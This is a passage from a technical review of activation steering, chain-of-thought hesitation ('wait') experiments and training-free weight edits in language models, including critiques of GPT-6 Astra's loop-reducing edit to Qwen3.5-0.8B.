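Ji and colleagues chose their layers partly by looking for layers where certain and uncertain questions form separate clusters. This makes sense only if a property is easiest to steer where it is easiest to read. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested this assumption on prompts with one-word answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", and found that whether it holds depends on how the property is read.

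A trained probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to steer. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, a logistic regression probe separated the target answers from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including the first, but steering in the early layers had no effect. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer where the probe did best raised the probability of the target answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

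The logit lens predicted much better where steering would work. At each layer, Billa measured how often the lens ranked the right answer first. This figure was zero up to layer 15 and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24, and steering worked mostly at the layers where it was high. Across 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia, its peak value also predicted which concepts could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For example, a vector that pushed "London" answers towards "Paris" made the model place Big Ben in Paris when added at layer 22, but had no effect at layer 13, in the middle of the model.

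The edit reaches the model's final step, where each word's score is roughly the sum of its score from the original vector and its score from the added direction. The edit therefore raises the probability of "Paris" if the direction alone gives "Paris" a high score.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, got almost the opposite result. He built vectors from correct and incorrect worked examples of 12 tasks, such as giving an antonym or a past tense, in six models. Steering with these vectors worked best at layers 2–8, while the logit lens found the right answers only at layers 28–32. In 10 of the 72 task–model combinations, steering worked even though the lens almost never found the answer at any layer.

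The two results are compatible if the vectors have different functions. Billa's vectors point to a particular answer, so they need to match the model's output. Nadaf's vectors specify the task, and later layers still have to work out the answer, so the vectors have to act early. A hedging direction might likewise promote opening words such as "I" and "Unfortunately", or it might make the model generally cautious, with later layers determining the wording. An edit that covers the whole second half of the model can't distinguish between these possibilities.

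The closest case in Billa's study is refusal, which doesn't depend on a single word. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the difference between harmful and harmless requests was already 65–88% readable at layers 0–2, but steering had no useful effect there. It worked well at layers 8–15, the second half of the model, which fits the range that Ji and colleagues used for verbal uncertainty.

The token position also matters. Kumaran and colleagues could change Gemma's confidence rating by steering at the last token of the answer but not at the first. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found essentially no relationship between the size of the difference between the example sets and how well steering worked.

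Results from a few models may not generalise either. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that many models didn't improve and some got worse. Those methods target factual accuracy and simple tasks, not hedging, but they too had looked reliable when researchers tried them on only a handful of models.

### One vector, four tasks

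Steering a model with a direction may not show what the direction means, even if the steering works every time. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with a negative tone, depending on how strongly he adds it. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one.

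The apparent meaning of a direction can depend on the steering strength. For example, two neurons in a later layer might respond to the same direction. The first becomes active above a strength of 1 and promotes "perhaps". The second becomes active above 3, blocks "perhaps" and makes the model write in Spanish. A researcher who tested only one strength would call this a hedging direction at 2 or a Spanish direction at 5.

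Hewitt's experiments show that vectors can behave this way, but not that a difference of averages usually does. He trained his vectors to do so, whereas Ji and colleagues averaged activations that the model produced by itself. Hewitt argues that averages in such high-dimensional spaces are odd too and that trained vectors steer better, so he fairly asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define what makes a vector natural. He also accepts that some directions may really act linearly.

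Random directions of equal length are the most common control, but they aren't sufficient. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found no systematic change in abstention with random directions, although it ran that control only once. Ji and colleagues got a more mixed result in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors cut confident errors on NQ-Open from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the real direction cut them to 26.2%. On TriviaQA, random vectors cut them by 3.2 points and the real direction by 4.3. However, random vectors barely changed the verbal uncertainty of wrong answers, so the effect on wording is much more specific to the direction than the fall in confident errors. But Hewitt's vector would presumably also beat a random one on all four of its tasks.

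Sweeps of steering strength are more relevant to his objection. In the sweeps by Ji and colleagues, verbal uncertainty kept changing in the expected direction as the strength increased across the range tested. Miao and Ungar found the same for numeric confidence, which in Llama rose from 18% to 86% on maths problems between the most negative and most positive strengths. But both sweeps measured only the property that the researchers wanted to change, and the vectors could also have changed something else.

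Tests on unrelated tasks can detect side effects of steering. Ji and colleagues showed that a direction from TriviaQA works nearly as well on the other two question sets, but all three consist of short factual questions. Billa measured how much each vector changed the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, and found that steering at the layers identified by the logit lens produced more of the intended effect relative to side effects. A similar test for hedging would apply the direction at every strength to arithmetic, translation and code. It may add doubt to the answers but should not otherwise change them.

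## Adding and removing doubt in chains of thought

Steering short factual answers mostly changed whether the models answered and how they worded their errors. Doubt could matter more in a chain of thought, where it can change the steps that follow. Suppose a model writes "17 × 24 = 398". The rest of the solution will use 398 if the next word is "so", but if it is "wait", the model may redo the multiplication and continue with the correct answer, 408.

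An experiment on hesitation can change the word "wait", the re-check that follows it, or whatever inside the model makes a re-check likely, such as an estimate of how well the solution is going. These don't always change together. For example, a model can write "wait" and then repeat the wrong answer 398, or correct it to 408 without hesitating in the text.

### Rewriting a model's own reasoning

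In the largest test of edits to the text, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct solutions from nine open-weight reasoning models, cut each at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and changed the text before the cut. The same model then continued the solution eight times, and they counted it as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Some edits added a wrong step or a made-up mathematical fact. Others replaced the last step with a Wikipedia paragraph or the start of an argument about something else.

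The models nearly always recovered, although the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. Another language model labeled which of the 20 sentences after each edit expressed doubt. In unedited solutions, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply just after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. For example, when a paragraph about slavery appeared in a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and went back to the number. This fits the idea that doubt helps models recover, but doubt predicted success only weakly, since it was only slightly more common in continuations that ended correctly.

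One of the seven edits, paraphrasing, came close to removing doubt. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, paraphrased everything before the cut. For example, it turned "But maybe there's a simpler way to think about it" into a plain statement that, for simplicity, the solution can use N directly. Only 6.8% of the paraphrased sentences expressed doubt, as did 7.6% of the sentences the original model wrote next. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, though the drop was small and accuracy stayed high. It also changed the sentence structure and layout of the reasoning, so the loss of doubt may not fully explain the drop.

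A more specific test, on logic problems, added the word "Wait" after each edit. This helped most when the edit had inserted the start of an unrelated argument, where the share of robust solutions rose by 20.5 percentage points at the earliest cut and by about 7 at the latest. After the other edits, including paraphrasing, the gain was never more than about 3 points. The gain also varied by model. At the earliest cut, it averaged 10.9 points for EXAONE-Deep-32B and 0.3 for QwQ-32B. Adding "Wait" can therefore improve correctness, but mainly when the model would otherwise have continued with irrelevant text.

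Recovering from the Wikipedia paragraph made solutions 53% to 665% longer, depending on the model. Paraphrasing shortened solutions by 22% to 62% in seven of the nine models, but the other two wrote more than three times as much as before. One of those two, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, also wrote about five times as much after a harmless extra step, so its increase probably had little to do with the paraphrase.

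### Inserting doubt into failed solutions

Von Recum and colleagues used only problems the models could already solve. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, instead collected wrong solutions to maths problems from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, two models that rarely correct themselves. They cut each solution at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length, inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue.

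This rescued about 15% of the failed solutions. Inserting "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" worked almost as well, even though it doesn't point to an error or ask for a re-check. Because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck, the researchers also ran a control in which the model continued from the same point without an inserted sentence. The control's success rate was close to zero at the 90% cut, where the inserted doubts still rescued some solutions.

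The experiment did not include a neutral control sentence, such as "Let me continue". Near the end of a solution, any sentence that delays the final answer might give the model another chance to find its mistake. The experiment also inserted doubts only into wrong solutions, where they could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a model solves 60 of 100 problems, correcting 15% of the 40 wrong answers gains six right answers, but turning 10% of the 60 right answers wrong loses six.

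Models that spontaneously express doubt often do so when nothing is wrong. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 find the places where four reasoning models questioned an earlier step without any visible error. On average, only 24.4% of these doubts appeared in wrong solutions. The researchers argue that even such an imprecise signal is useful, because many wrong solutions never produce a visible contradiction that would prompt a correction. That is reasonable if an unnecessary check usually confirms the right answer and mainly adds text.

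They also offer a theory of why written doubt helps. Let H be the entropy of the model's answer given the text so far. Assume that whenever H is above some threshold η, the model writes a doubt word with probability at least ρ at each step, and that each such word lowers H by at least δ. If H starts at H₀, the expected number of steps until it falls to the threshold is at most

(H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

With H₀ = 2, η = 0.2, ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 1,800 tokens, so even rare doubts are enough for the model to settle on an answer eventually. However, this result depends mostly on the second assumption. A "wait" that only leads the model to repeat a step doesn't lower H. Even when entropy is low, the answer the model has settled on may be wrong.

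Doubt can influence later text without being written down, contrary to another part of the theory. Kim and colleagues argue that the model has to write doubt down first, because it generates each token from the tokens before it. But attention also gives later tokens access to the activations at earlier ones. The confidence signal that Kumaran and colleagues traced in Gemma travelled this way, from the line break after the answer to the rating, without appearing in the text. Written doubt may still have a stronger effect.

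### Banning "wait"

If writing "wait" helps models reason, preventing it should lower accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, using a method called NoWait. Just before the model picks each token, NoWait gives a very low score to every token on a banned list, so the model almost always picks something else. NoWait doesn't edit the model's activations or weights.

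The table shows percentage accuracy on three maths competitions before and after the ban, with the change in token count in brackets.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 91.3 → 95.5 (−30%) | 90.0 → 96.0 (−28%) | 97.5 → 96.7 (−13%) |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 → 71.3 (−16%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (−26%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (−16%) |
| AIME 2025 | 66.7 → 68.0 (−31%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (−23%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (−14%) |

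Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points in a single run. The figures are averages over five runs, but most of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Overall, these models wrote much less and solved about as many problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they wrote 11.67% fewer tokens and were slightly less accurate.

The results for models that answer questions about images and videos are less favourable.

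| Benchmark | Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | QvQ-72B-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 61.3 → 58.7 (−51%) | 65.8 → 63.8 (−21%) |
| MMMU | 57.0 → 55.2 (−40%) | 66.9 → 66.7 (−21%) |
| MathVista | 71.5 → 69.4 (−43%) | 73.5 → 70.9 (−30%) |
| EMMA-mini | 34.8 → 27.5 (−60%) | 32.0 → 28.0 (−26%) |
| MMVU (video) | – | 64.1 → 62.2 (−27%) |
| VSI-Bench (video) | – | 22.5 → 22.6 (−20%) |

Accuracy fell in nine of these ten comparisons. For both models, it fell most on EMMA-mini, where it was already low, and Kimi lost about a fifth of its right answers there.

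The ban removes the words but only some of the re-checks. In one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B normally went through essentially the same algebra five times. Under the ban, it still rejected a false solution and checked its result against the original equations. The banned list also covers much more than hesitation markers. It includes the hedge "maybe" and ordinary words such as "but", "now", "other" and "any", so a loss of accuracy could come from the awkwardness of writing without them.

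### Why the results differ

Kim and colleagues ran a similar test and found a clearer drop in performance. They banned nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Performance fell by around 10%, even though the models sometimes still expressed doubt in other ways.

The type of training probably explains part of the difference. A distilled model learns to reason by imitating another model's solutions. Wang and colleagues class the three models in their maths table as trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers. They also tested three smaller, distilled Qwen3 models, and there the ban lowered scores by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. They suggest that distilled models depend more on the familiar form of a solution, so banning the word that normally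 opens a check also disrupts the check. The models' smaller size could be another reason. But size can't explain everything, because the larger of Kim and colleagues' models is the same size as QwQ-32B and was probably built from the same base model.

Problem difficulty matters too. Under the ban, the distilled models did about as well as Qwen3-32B on AMC, the easiest of the three competitions, and fell behind only on AIME. In Vitenko's results with a steering vector, losses were also larger on competition problems than on school-level ones.

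Models trained by reinforcement learning may also lose accuracy under NoWait. Ge, Liu and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Already Know the Answer Before They Finish Thinking?*, list NoWait results on Olympiad Bench, a set of 675 hard problems. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 62.6%, or by about 28 problems. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by 10 points, but that is only three problems. The Olympiad Bench result deserves more weight because the set is larger, and it suggests that the ban removes some useful checks.

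The token budget can hide such a loss. Wang and colleagues counted a solution as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens without finishing. QwQ-32B normally averaged 15,240 tokens on AIME 2025, so some of its solutions probably hit the limit. Suppose 10% of solutions hit the limit, the ban cuts this to 4%, and half of the newly finished solutions are right. Accuracy would rise by 3 points even if the model reasoned no better. With a larger budget, more of those solutions would have finished without the ban, and the ban would look worse.

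The position of the "wait" may also matter. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces at successive points, asked the model for its answer at each cut and measured the probability of the correct one. In traces that ended correctly, this probability tended to jump at some point instead of rising steadily. A "wait" before the jump often began a new attempt, while a "wait" after it usually re-checked an answer the model had already reached. If so, banning the word throughout a trace would mostly save tokens after the jump, but before the jump it could prevent the model from finding the answer.

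Hwang and colleagues also found that, in a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average probability of "Wait" at the start of a paragraph was higher in traces that ended wrong (25.8%) than in traces that ended right (15.4%). As with hedges in answers, hard problems could explain both the higher probability and the errors.

### Training the hesitation away

A model banned from using certain words can still express doubt in others. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues trained five models on their own solutions to 800 problems, written under an instruction not to express doubt. Although all of these solutions were correct, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0% to 43.3% (from 24 problems solved to 13), and the other four models also lost accuracy. The reasoning models also questioned their earlier steps less often, so the training changed how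 much they re-checked their work as well as how they worded it.

Losing the re-checks is a plausible reason for the drop, but the training may also have taught other habits. Solutions that express no doubt are probably shorter, and the problems a model can solve that way are probably easier, so the models may have learned to stop too soon. Kim and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, but a comparison with models trained on 800 of their ordinary solutions would have been more informative.

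Kim and colleagues also trained models on 800 solutions full of doubt, which averaged 77 uses of "wait" each. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by up to 2.6 times in three models but fell in several others, which had assigned very low probabilities to words such as "Wait" in these solutions before training. They call written doubt a linguistic habit that models can pick up quickly, and the three successes fit that description. However, the solutions came from strong reasoning models and contained much besides doubt, so the gains can't be attributed to doubt alone.

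### A direction for being on the right track

Researchers can test what leads up to a "wait" by changing the model's activations instead of its text. Jiang and colleagues cite three 2025 studies, led by Constantin Venhoff, Jake Ward and Dmitrii Troitskii, that found directions that modulate reasoning and self-correction. Troitskii's study examines the model's internal state before "wait". Jiang and colleagues looked for a more general direction, which they call the value axis, that represents how likely the model's current approach is to succeed.

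They built the vector from 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph the player wrote after discovering the rule and split it at the point where it satisfied the rule, such as the dash in "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". They subtracted the average activation before that point from the average after it, then averaged the differences over all conversations. At the best layers, the vector separated the two parts of a paragraph with an AUROC above 0.95 for 25 new rules. But the second part always comes later in the paragraph, so some of this score could reflect position rather than success.

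The results on maths problems suggest that the axis captures more than position. Qwen3-8B wrote ten solutions to each of 455 AIME problems. Solutions with words such as "Wait" had lower values on average, even when the researchers compared the same stretches of text, and the value dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. Steering at layer 21 towards low value made the model backtrack more often, and steering towards high value made it backtrack less often.

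Steering also changed the model's answers about whether a partial solution would turn out to be correct. When steered towards high value, the model said "yes" more often when asked if the solution would be correct and less often when asked if it would be incorrect, so the edit didn't simply make "yes" more likely. This is the clearest case of an edit that changes the judgement of progress and the hesitation together. Jiang and colleagues detected backtracking from a list of phrases, so they would have missed a re-check that used none of them. They also didn't measure whether steering changed the share of right answers, which leaves open whether correctness depends on this direction.

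Their tests on code give some reason to doubt that a high value means a correct solution. Working programs got higher values than corrupted versions did. But the axis distinguished working programs less well from versions with logical bugs than from versions with shuffled lines or single-letter variable names, even though renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working. The value therefore seems to depend partly on how orderly the code looks.

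Training can also raise the value for reasons unrelated to correctness. Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "keyboard", over other words in a list. The value at that word rose, and the models wrote fewer explanatory comments when asked to use their preferred word in the names in a program. Steering towards high value might therefore stop a model from checking its solution, whether or not the solution is correct.

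A single value also doesn't show what the model is unsure about. *U-Space* scores four kinds of uncertainty at each token of a reasoning trace, but the scores show only how the mix changes, not the total amount of uncertainty.

### Editing only the steps that look wrong

SHEAR, a method by Ge and colleagues, combines a steering direction with a probe that judges each step. They recorded activations at the start of each step on 500 maths problems with known answers. For each problem, they found the point where the model's running answer settled, meaning it was right in at least half of the steps that followed. The steering direction v is the activation at that point minus the average activation afterwards, averaged over problems and scaled to length 1. It points from redundant further working towards the state in which the answer has just settled.

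The probe learned to predict whether the running answer was right at each step much better than the model's token probabilities did. With ten input numbers each, a classifier on activations reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.72 for one on token probabilities. A larger probe on the full activations reached 0.98.

While the model works on a new problem, the probe gives each step a score c between 0 and 1, and the edit depends on that score:

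- If c is below a low threshold τ, the strength is −3(τ − c)/τ, so the edit pushes away from the settled state.
- If c is above a high threshold, the edit pushes very slightly towards the settled state, with a strength of at most 0.01.
- Between the two thresholds, there is no edit.

For example, if τ is 0.2 and c is 0.05, the strength is −2.25. When the probe's recent scores fluctuate, the method multiplies the strength by up to 3. The method therefore mainly adds doubt at steps that are probably wrong.

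SHEAR raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy from 89.2% to 95.5% on GSM8K, from 46.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2024, and from 56.1% to 59.4% on Olympiad Bench. A random direction with the same probe raised GSM8K accuracy to 91.2%. On the 1,319 GSM8K problems, that is about 26 more correct answers, compared with about 83 for SHEAR. So this edit does affect correctness, and much of the gain comes from the particular direction.

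The gain can't be attributed to hesitation, because Ge and colleagues didn't report whether the edited models wrote "wait" or re-checked more often. The method also gives the model outside information, since the probe learned from an answer key which steps tend to be right. The gain therefore shows what a model can do with the probe's help, rather than the effect of more self-doubt alone.

When the researchers reversed the direction, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0.7%. They take this as evidence that the direction encodes real structure in the model's reasoning. But, as they acknowledge, reversing the direction also reverses the rule for applying it. The edit then pushes the model towards the settled state at the steps that are probably wrong.

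Settling too early is unlikely to explain the 0.7% score. In another test, Ge and colleagues pushed the same model towards the settled state at every step with a fixed strength of 3, and it still scored 90.5%. It scored 87.1% with a prompt designed to make it skip its reasoning. The main difference with the reversed edit is that fluctuating scores can make it up to three times as strong, so it may have damaged the model's ability to write a usable answer. The comparison with random directions is better evidence that this direction matters for reasoning.

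### Before and after the model commits

An edit may also have less effect once the model has committed to an answer. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama-3.2-3B. In one problem, a book makes a 10% profit when it sells for 27.50, and the model has to find the profit or loss at 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the answer is a 3% profit. The model worked out the cost correctly, then wrote "we can calculate the loss" and concluded that there was a 3% loss.

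The researchers resampled the rest of the solution from each token to see which answers the model could still reach. They also made a steering vector for "3% profit" from the difference in averages between 500 solutions with that answer and 500 with other answers. Steering worked fairly well until the word "loss" and almost never worked afterwards. The probability of reaching "3% profit" without steering dropped at the same word. Across the tokens of this solution, this probability and the success of steering had a correlation of 0.57, with both on logarithmic scales.

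This edit changed the answer without going through hesitation or a re-check. The correlation is weak evidence because it comes from one problem and one small model, and the tokens within a solution aren't independent. The result could mean either that the model's internal state had become fixed, or that the written word "loss" kept pulling the solution back however much the vector changed the activations.

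In a second experiment, on ten problems, probes on Llama's activations predicted the distribution of its final answers better than probes on the activations of another model, Gemma-2-2B, processing the same text. This suggests that Llama's activations contain information about its final answers that isn't available from the text alone.

Inserting "Wait, is that correct?" also rescued a smaller share of solutions when they were cut later. Its advantage over no insertion was largest near the end of the solution only because continuing without it failed even more often. Written doubt may also work better than steering at that stage, because it gives the model a reason to go back and question the word "loss", whereas a vector towards "3% profit" leaves that word unchallenged in the solution.

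## Editing weights without training

Steering and ablation work only while extra code changes the activations. A researcher can make many of these edits permanent by using the direction to calculate new weights, which takes a little arithmetic and no training.

### Writing an ablation into the weights

An attention or MLP block ends with a matrix W. The block multiplies its internal activations h by W and adds the result, Wh, to the residual stream. To remove a direction r of length 1 from that output, one subtracts the output's component along r:

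Wh − r(r·Wh) = (I − r·rᵀ)Wh

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and r·rᵀ is the square matrix of all products of two entries of r. The part in brackets is the same for every token and every text, so one can multiply it into W once and store the result:

W' = (I − r·rᵀ)W

Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and the block's output is (1, 2). The component along r is 0.6×1 + 0.8×2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 times r, or (1.32, 1.76), leaves (−0.32, 0.24). Multiplying the output by the matrix I − r·rᵀ gives the same answer. Its rows are (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), so the new output is 0.64×1 − 0.48×2 = −0.32 and −0.48×1 + 0.36×2 = 0.24.

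Apart from rounding, this is the same as ablating r from the block's output at every token during a run. The residual stream can still have a component along r, because other blocks also write to it. If the stream is (3, 1) before the block, its component along r is 2.6. The edited block adds (−0.32, 0.24), which leaves that component at 2.6, whereas ablating r from the stream at that point would bring it to zero. Matching an ablation of the stream at every layer requires applying the same projection to the input vectors of all tokens, every matrix that writes to the stream, and any constant terms. Even then, the match fails if the model rescales each coordinate of a block's output separately before adding it to the stream.

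A weight edit also can't target a single token position, so it can't exactly reproduce an intervention like the one Kumaran and colleagues made at the line break after the answer.

Multiplying r·rᵀ by a number α makes the edit weaker or stronger. With α = 1 the component disappears. Any α above 1 reverses the component's sign and pushes the model the other way. With α = 2 the component changes sign but keeps its size, and with α = 6 it becomes −5 times what it was, so the 2.2 in the example would become −11.

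*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a general method for turning a steering direction into edits of individual components. In the earlier *ThinkEdit* (2025), three of the same researchers found a direction for the length of a model's reasoning. They edited the output weights of about 4% of the attention heads, or 0.2% of all parameters, to fix reasoning that stopped too early. In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) point out that such work reports overall accuracy and token counts. An edit can improve both without enabling the model to solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

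### GPT-6 Astra edits a smaller model

Another language model made the best-known edit of this kind. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small reasoning model from Alibaba, at mathematics without training it. Qwen3.5-0.8B often gets stuck re-checking its work, repeating phrases such as "wait, let me verify" until it runs out of tokens. Astra could write Python code and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems or texts.

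Barry (2026) describes the steps in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, and Takehi and colleagues published full logs of them. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds of text gave a "loop direction". Astra then reduced or reversed this direction in the output matrices of the MLP blocks in layers 15 and 19, and tested each version of the model on practice problems.

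| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The row for α = 1 is the ablation derived above. It shows that the model's ordinary output along this direction in these two layers helps prevent correct answers, since a random direction made little difference. Higher values of α add a push that the unedited model never produces.

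For the final edit, Astra chose the 64 columns in each matrix that wrote most along the loop direction on looping text. A column holds the 1,024 weights through which one neuron writes to the stream, so the edit covered 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The share of runs that reached the 32,768-token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

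Other researchers have reproduced this result, with the edited model scoring 50.9% in Barry's run and 51.7% in Yang and colleagues'. Astra's search for the edit looks less dependable. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that Takehi and colleagues ran the search only once for each allowance of test batches, and that with 25 batches instead of 50 the resulting edit scored only 14.1%. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that Astra found this edit by writing programs and running the model, as a human engineer would, rather than by reading raw weights, as it did in some other experiments. This objection affects what one can conclude about Astra, but it does not cast doubt on whether the edit works.

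### The same edit as steering

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California San Diego replied in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that Astra had reinvented activation steering. They show that the edit pushes the activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations.

This follows from the formula. The edit changes every column by some multiple of the same loop direction u. If the vector c lists those multiples, one for each neuron, the edited block adds an extra

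(c·h)u

to the residual stream. In ordinary steering, the researcher fixes the strength in advance. Here it is c·h, so it changes from token to token. Suppose the edit covers two neurons and c is (−0.5, −0.2). If their activations are 1 and 2 during productive reasoning, the push is −0.9. If they rise to 4 and 5 inside a loop, it is −3.

The actual neurons behave similarly. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, a website that runs both versions of the model side by side, shows the push for four recorded loops, and it was about two to four times as large inside a loop as in the rest of the same run. The edited model was also less certain to continue the loop. When it processed the unedited model's looping text, it gave 15.9% of the loop's tokens a probability below 90%, compared with 0.4% for the unedited model. A token with a probability of 85% still appears most of the time, but the model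 has many chances to leave a loop that is hundreds of tokens long.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues improved on Astra's edit by training the vector that sets the strength while keeping the direction. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much more effective direction than the model's real reasoning traces did. Barry's results also favor Astra's direction, though less strongly. He chose c by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best numbers under a set of constraints. He required a strong push on looping tokens and almost none on productive ones. With Astra's direction, this edit changed an eighth as many weights and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 47.8% for a direction from the model's own traces.

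The model computes the same thing whether the result is called weight editing or steering, but the distinction affects what the result can show about location. As with steering during a run, a successful intervention at layers 15 and 19 shows that changes there can move the model out of a loop, but it does not show that the loop starts there.

### Better reasoning or more finished answers

The rise in accuracy from 7.9% to 48.1% could mean that the model reasons better, or only that it now reaches the end of its reasoning. Dividing the share of right answers by the share of finished runs can help tell these apart only if every right answer came from a finished run. For the edited model, which finished 66.9% of runs within the limit, the division gives 72%. For the unedited model, which finished 7.0%, it gives an impossible 113%, so some unfinished runs must have been counted as right.

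A looping model can write down its answer, start to check it and never stop. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) therefore reports two scores. The first accepts the last answer the model marked as final, even if the text breaks off later. The second, the strict score, treats unfinished answers as wrong. In Syed's run of Astra's edit, the model scored 55.7% on the first and 52.1% on the second. It finished 67.8% of its answers and got 76.8% of those right.

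The edit seems to have made the model much worse by that measure because the edited model also finishes harder problems and gets more of them wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the unedited model was right on 98.6% of the answers it finished, but it finished only 7.1% of its answers, mostly on problems easy enough to solve before a loop began.

A fairer comparison of the edited and unedited models uses the 68 MATH-500 problems on which the unedited model sometimes finished and sometimes looped. When the edit turned a looping run into a finished one, the answer was right 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.5% when the unedited model finished. On these problems, the edit made the model finish more often, but there was no sign that it reasoned better.

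Yang and colleagues then tried to get the same gain without changing the weights. When they used a setting that turns off Qwen3.5-0.8B's long reasoning, the model scored 48.6%, which was 93% of the gain they had measured from the edit. On GSM8K, the set of school-level problems, the same setting recovered 82% of the gain. Raising the unedited model's limit from 32,768 to 81,920 tokens let it finish only one of the 454 answers that had run out of tokens before.

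The edit might still let the model solve a few problems that it could never solve otherwise. To check, the researchers took the 426 MATH-500 problems on which the unedited model ran out of tokens in all four attempts. They gave the unedited model 32 more attempts at each, using eight changes to how it generates text, such as turning off the reasoning, raising the temperature or cutting off detected loops. It solved 325 of the problems at least once, and those problems accounted for 97.7% of the edited model's right answers. On the remaining 101 problems, the edited model solved 36 in 32 attempts, while the unedited model with its reasoning turned off solved 55 in 32 new attempts.

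This test would miss a small gain in ability. Yang and colleagues checked its sensitivity on a copy of the model trained on solutions from a model more than ten times its size. On GSM8K, the copy solved clearly more of the out-of-reach problems than the unedited model did with its reasoning off. On MATH-500 it didn't, so the test could miss a real improvement of that size there.

On MATH-500 problems that both versions finished, the edited model was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the model with reasoning turned off. Long reasoning apparently helps this model when it finishes. But on problems that both methods finished, the edit was no more accurate than cutting off detected loops or raising the temperature, so its advantage over turning off reasoning seems to come from reasoning the model could already do.

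The edited model also uses many tokens. On MATH-500, a majority vote over four short answers with reasoning turned off scored 56.1% using about 15,100 tokens per problem, while one answer from the edited model scored 51.7% using 21,900. The vote did about as well as the edit on GSM8K but scored 5.5 points lower on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Whether unfinished answers can count matters most on that test, because even a model stuck in a loop may have named an option. Turning off reasoning recovered 56% of the edit's gain there when unfinished answers could count and 77% when they couldn't.

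Takehi and colleagues had already written that fixing the loops lets the model finish answers "it could already work out". Their control supports this. Maier reports that Astra raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

### What ordinary training finds

Syed tested whether the loops could be stopped without a frontier model. He had Qwen3.5-0.8B answer about 7,500 training problems with its reasoning turned off, kept up to two correct answers for each, and rewrote them in the format the model uses for long reasoning. He then measured how strongly each weight affected the model's fit to the resulting 7,111 examples, and trained only the weights with the largest effect. This took between two and nine minutes on one graphics processor.

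With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model scored 15.4% on MATH-500 but finished at most two of its 500 answers. Nearly all of its about 77 correct answers therefore came from unfinished text, and the 4k scores can't be used to calculate accuracy among finished answers. Under the same scoring, training 140 weights raised the score to 39.0%, training 1,398 to 42.9%, and training 139,750 to 45.5%. Astra's edit reached only about 19% at this limit.

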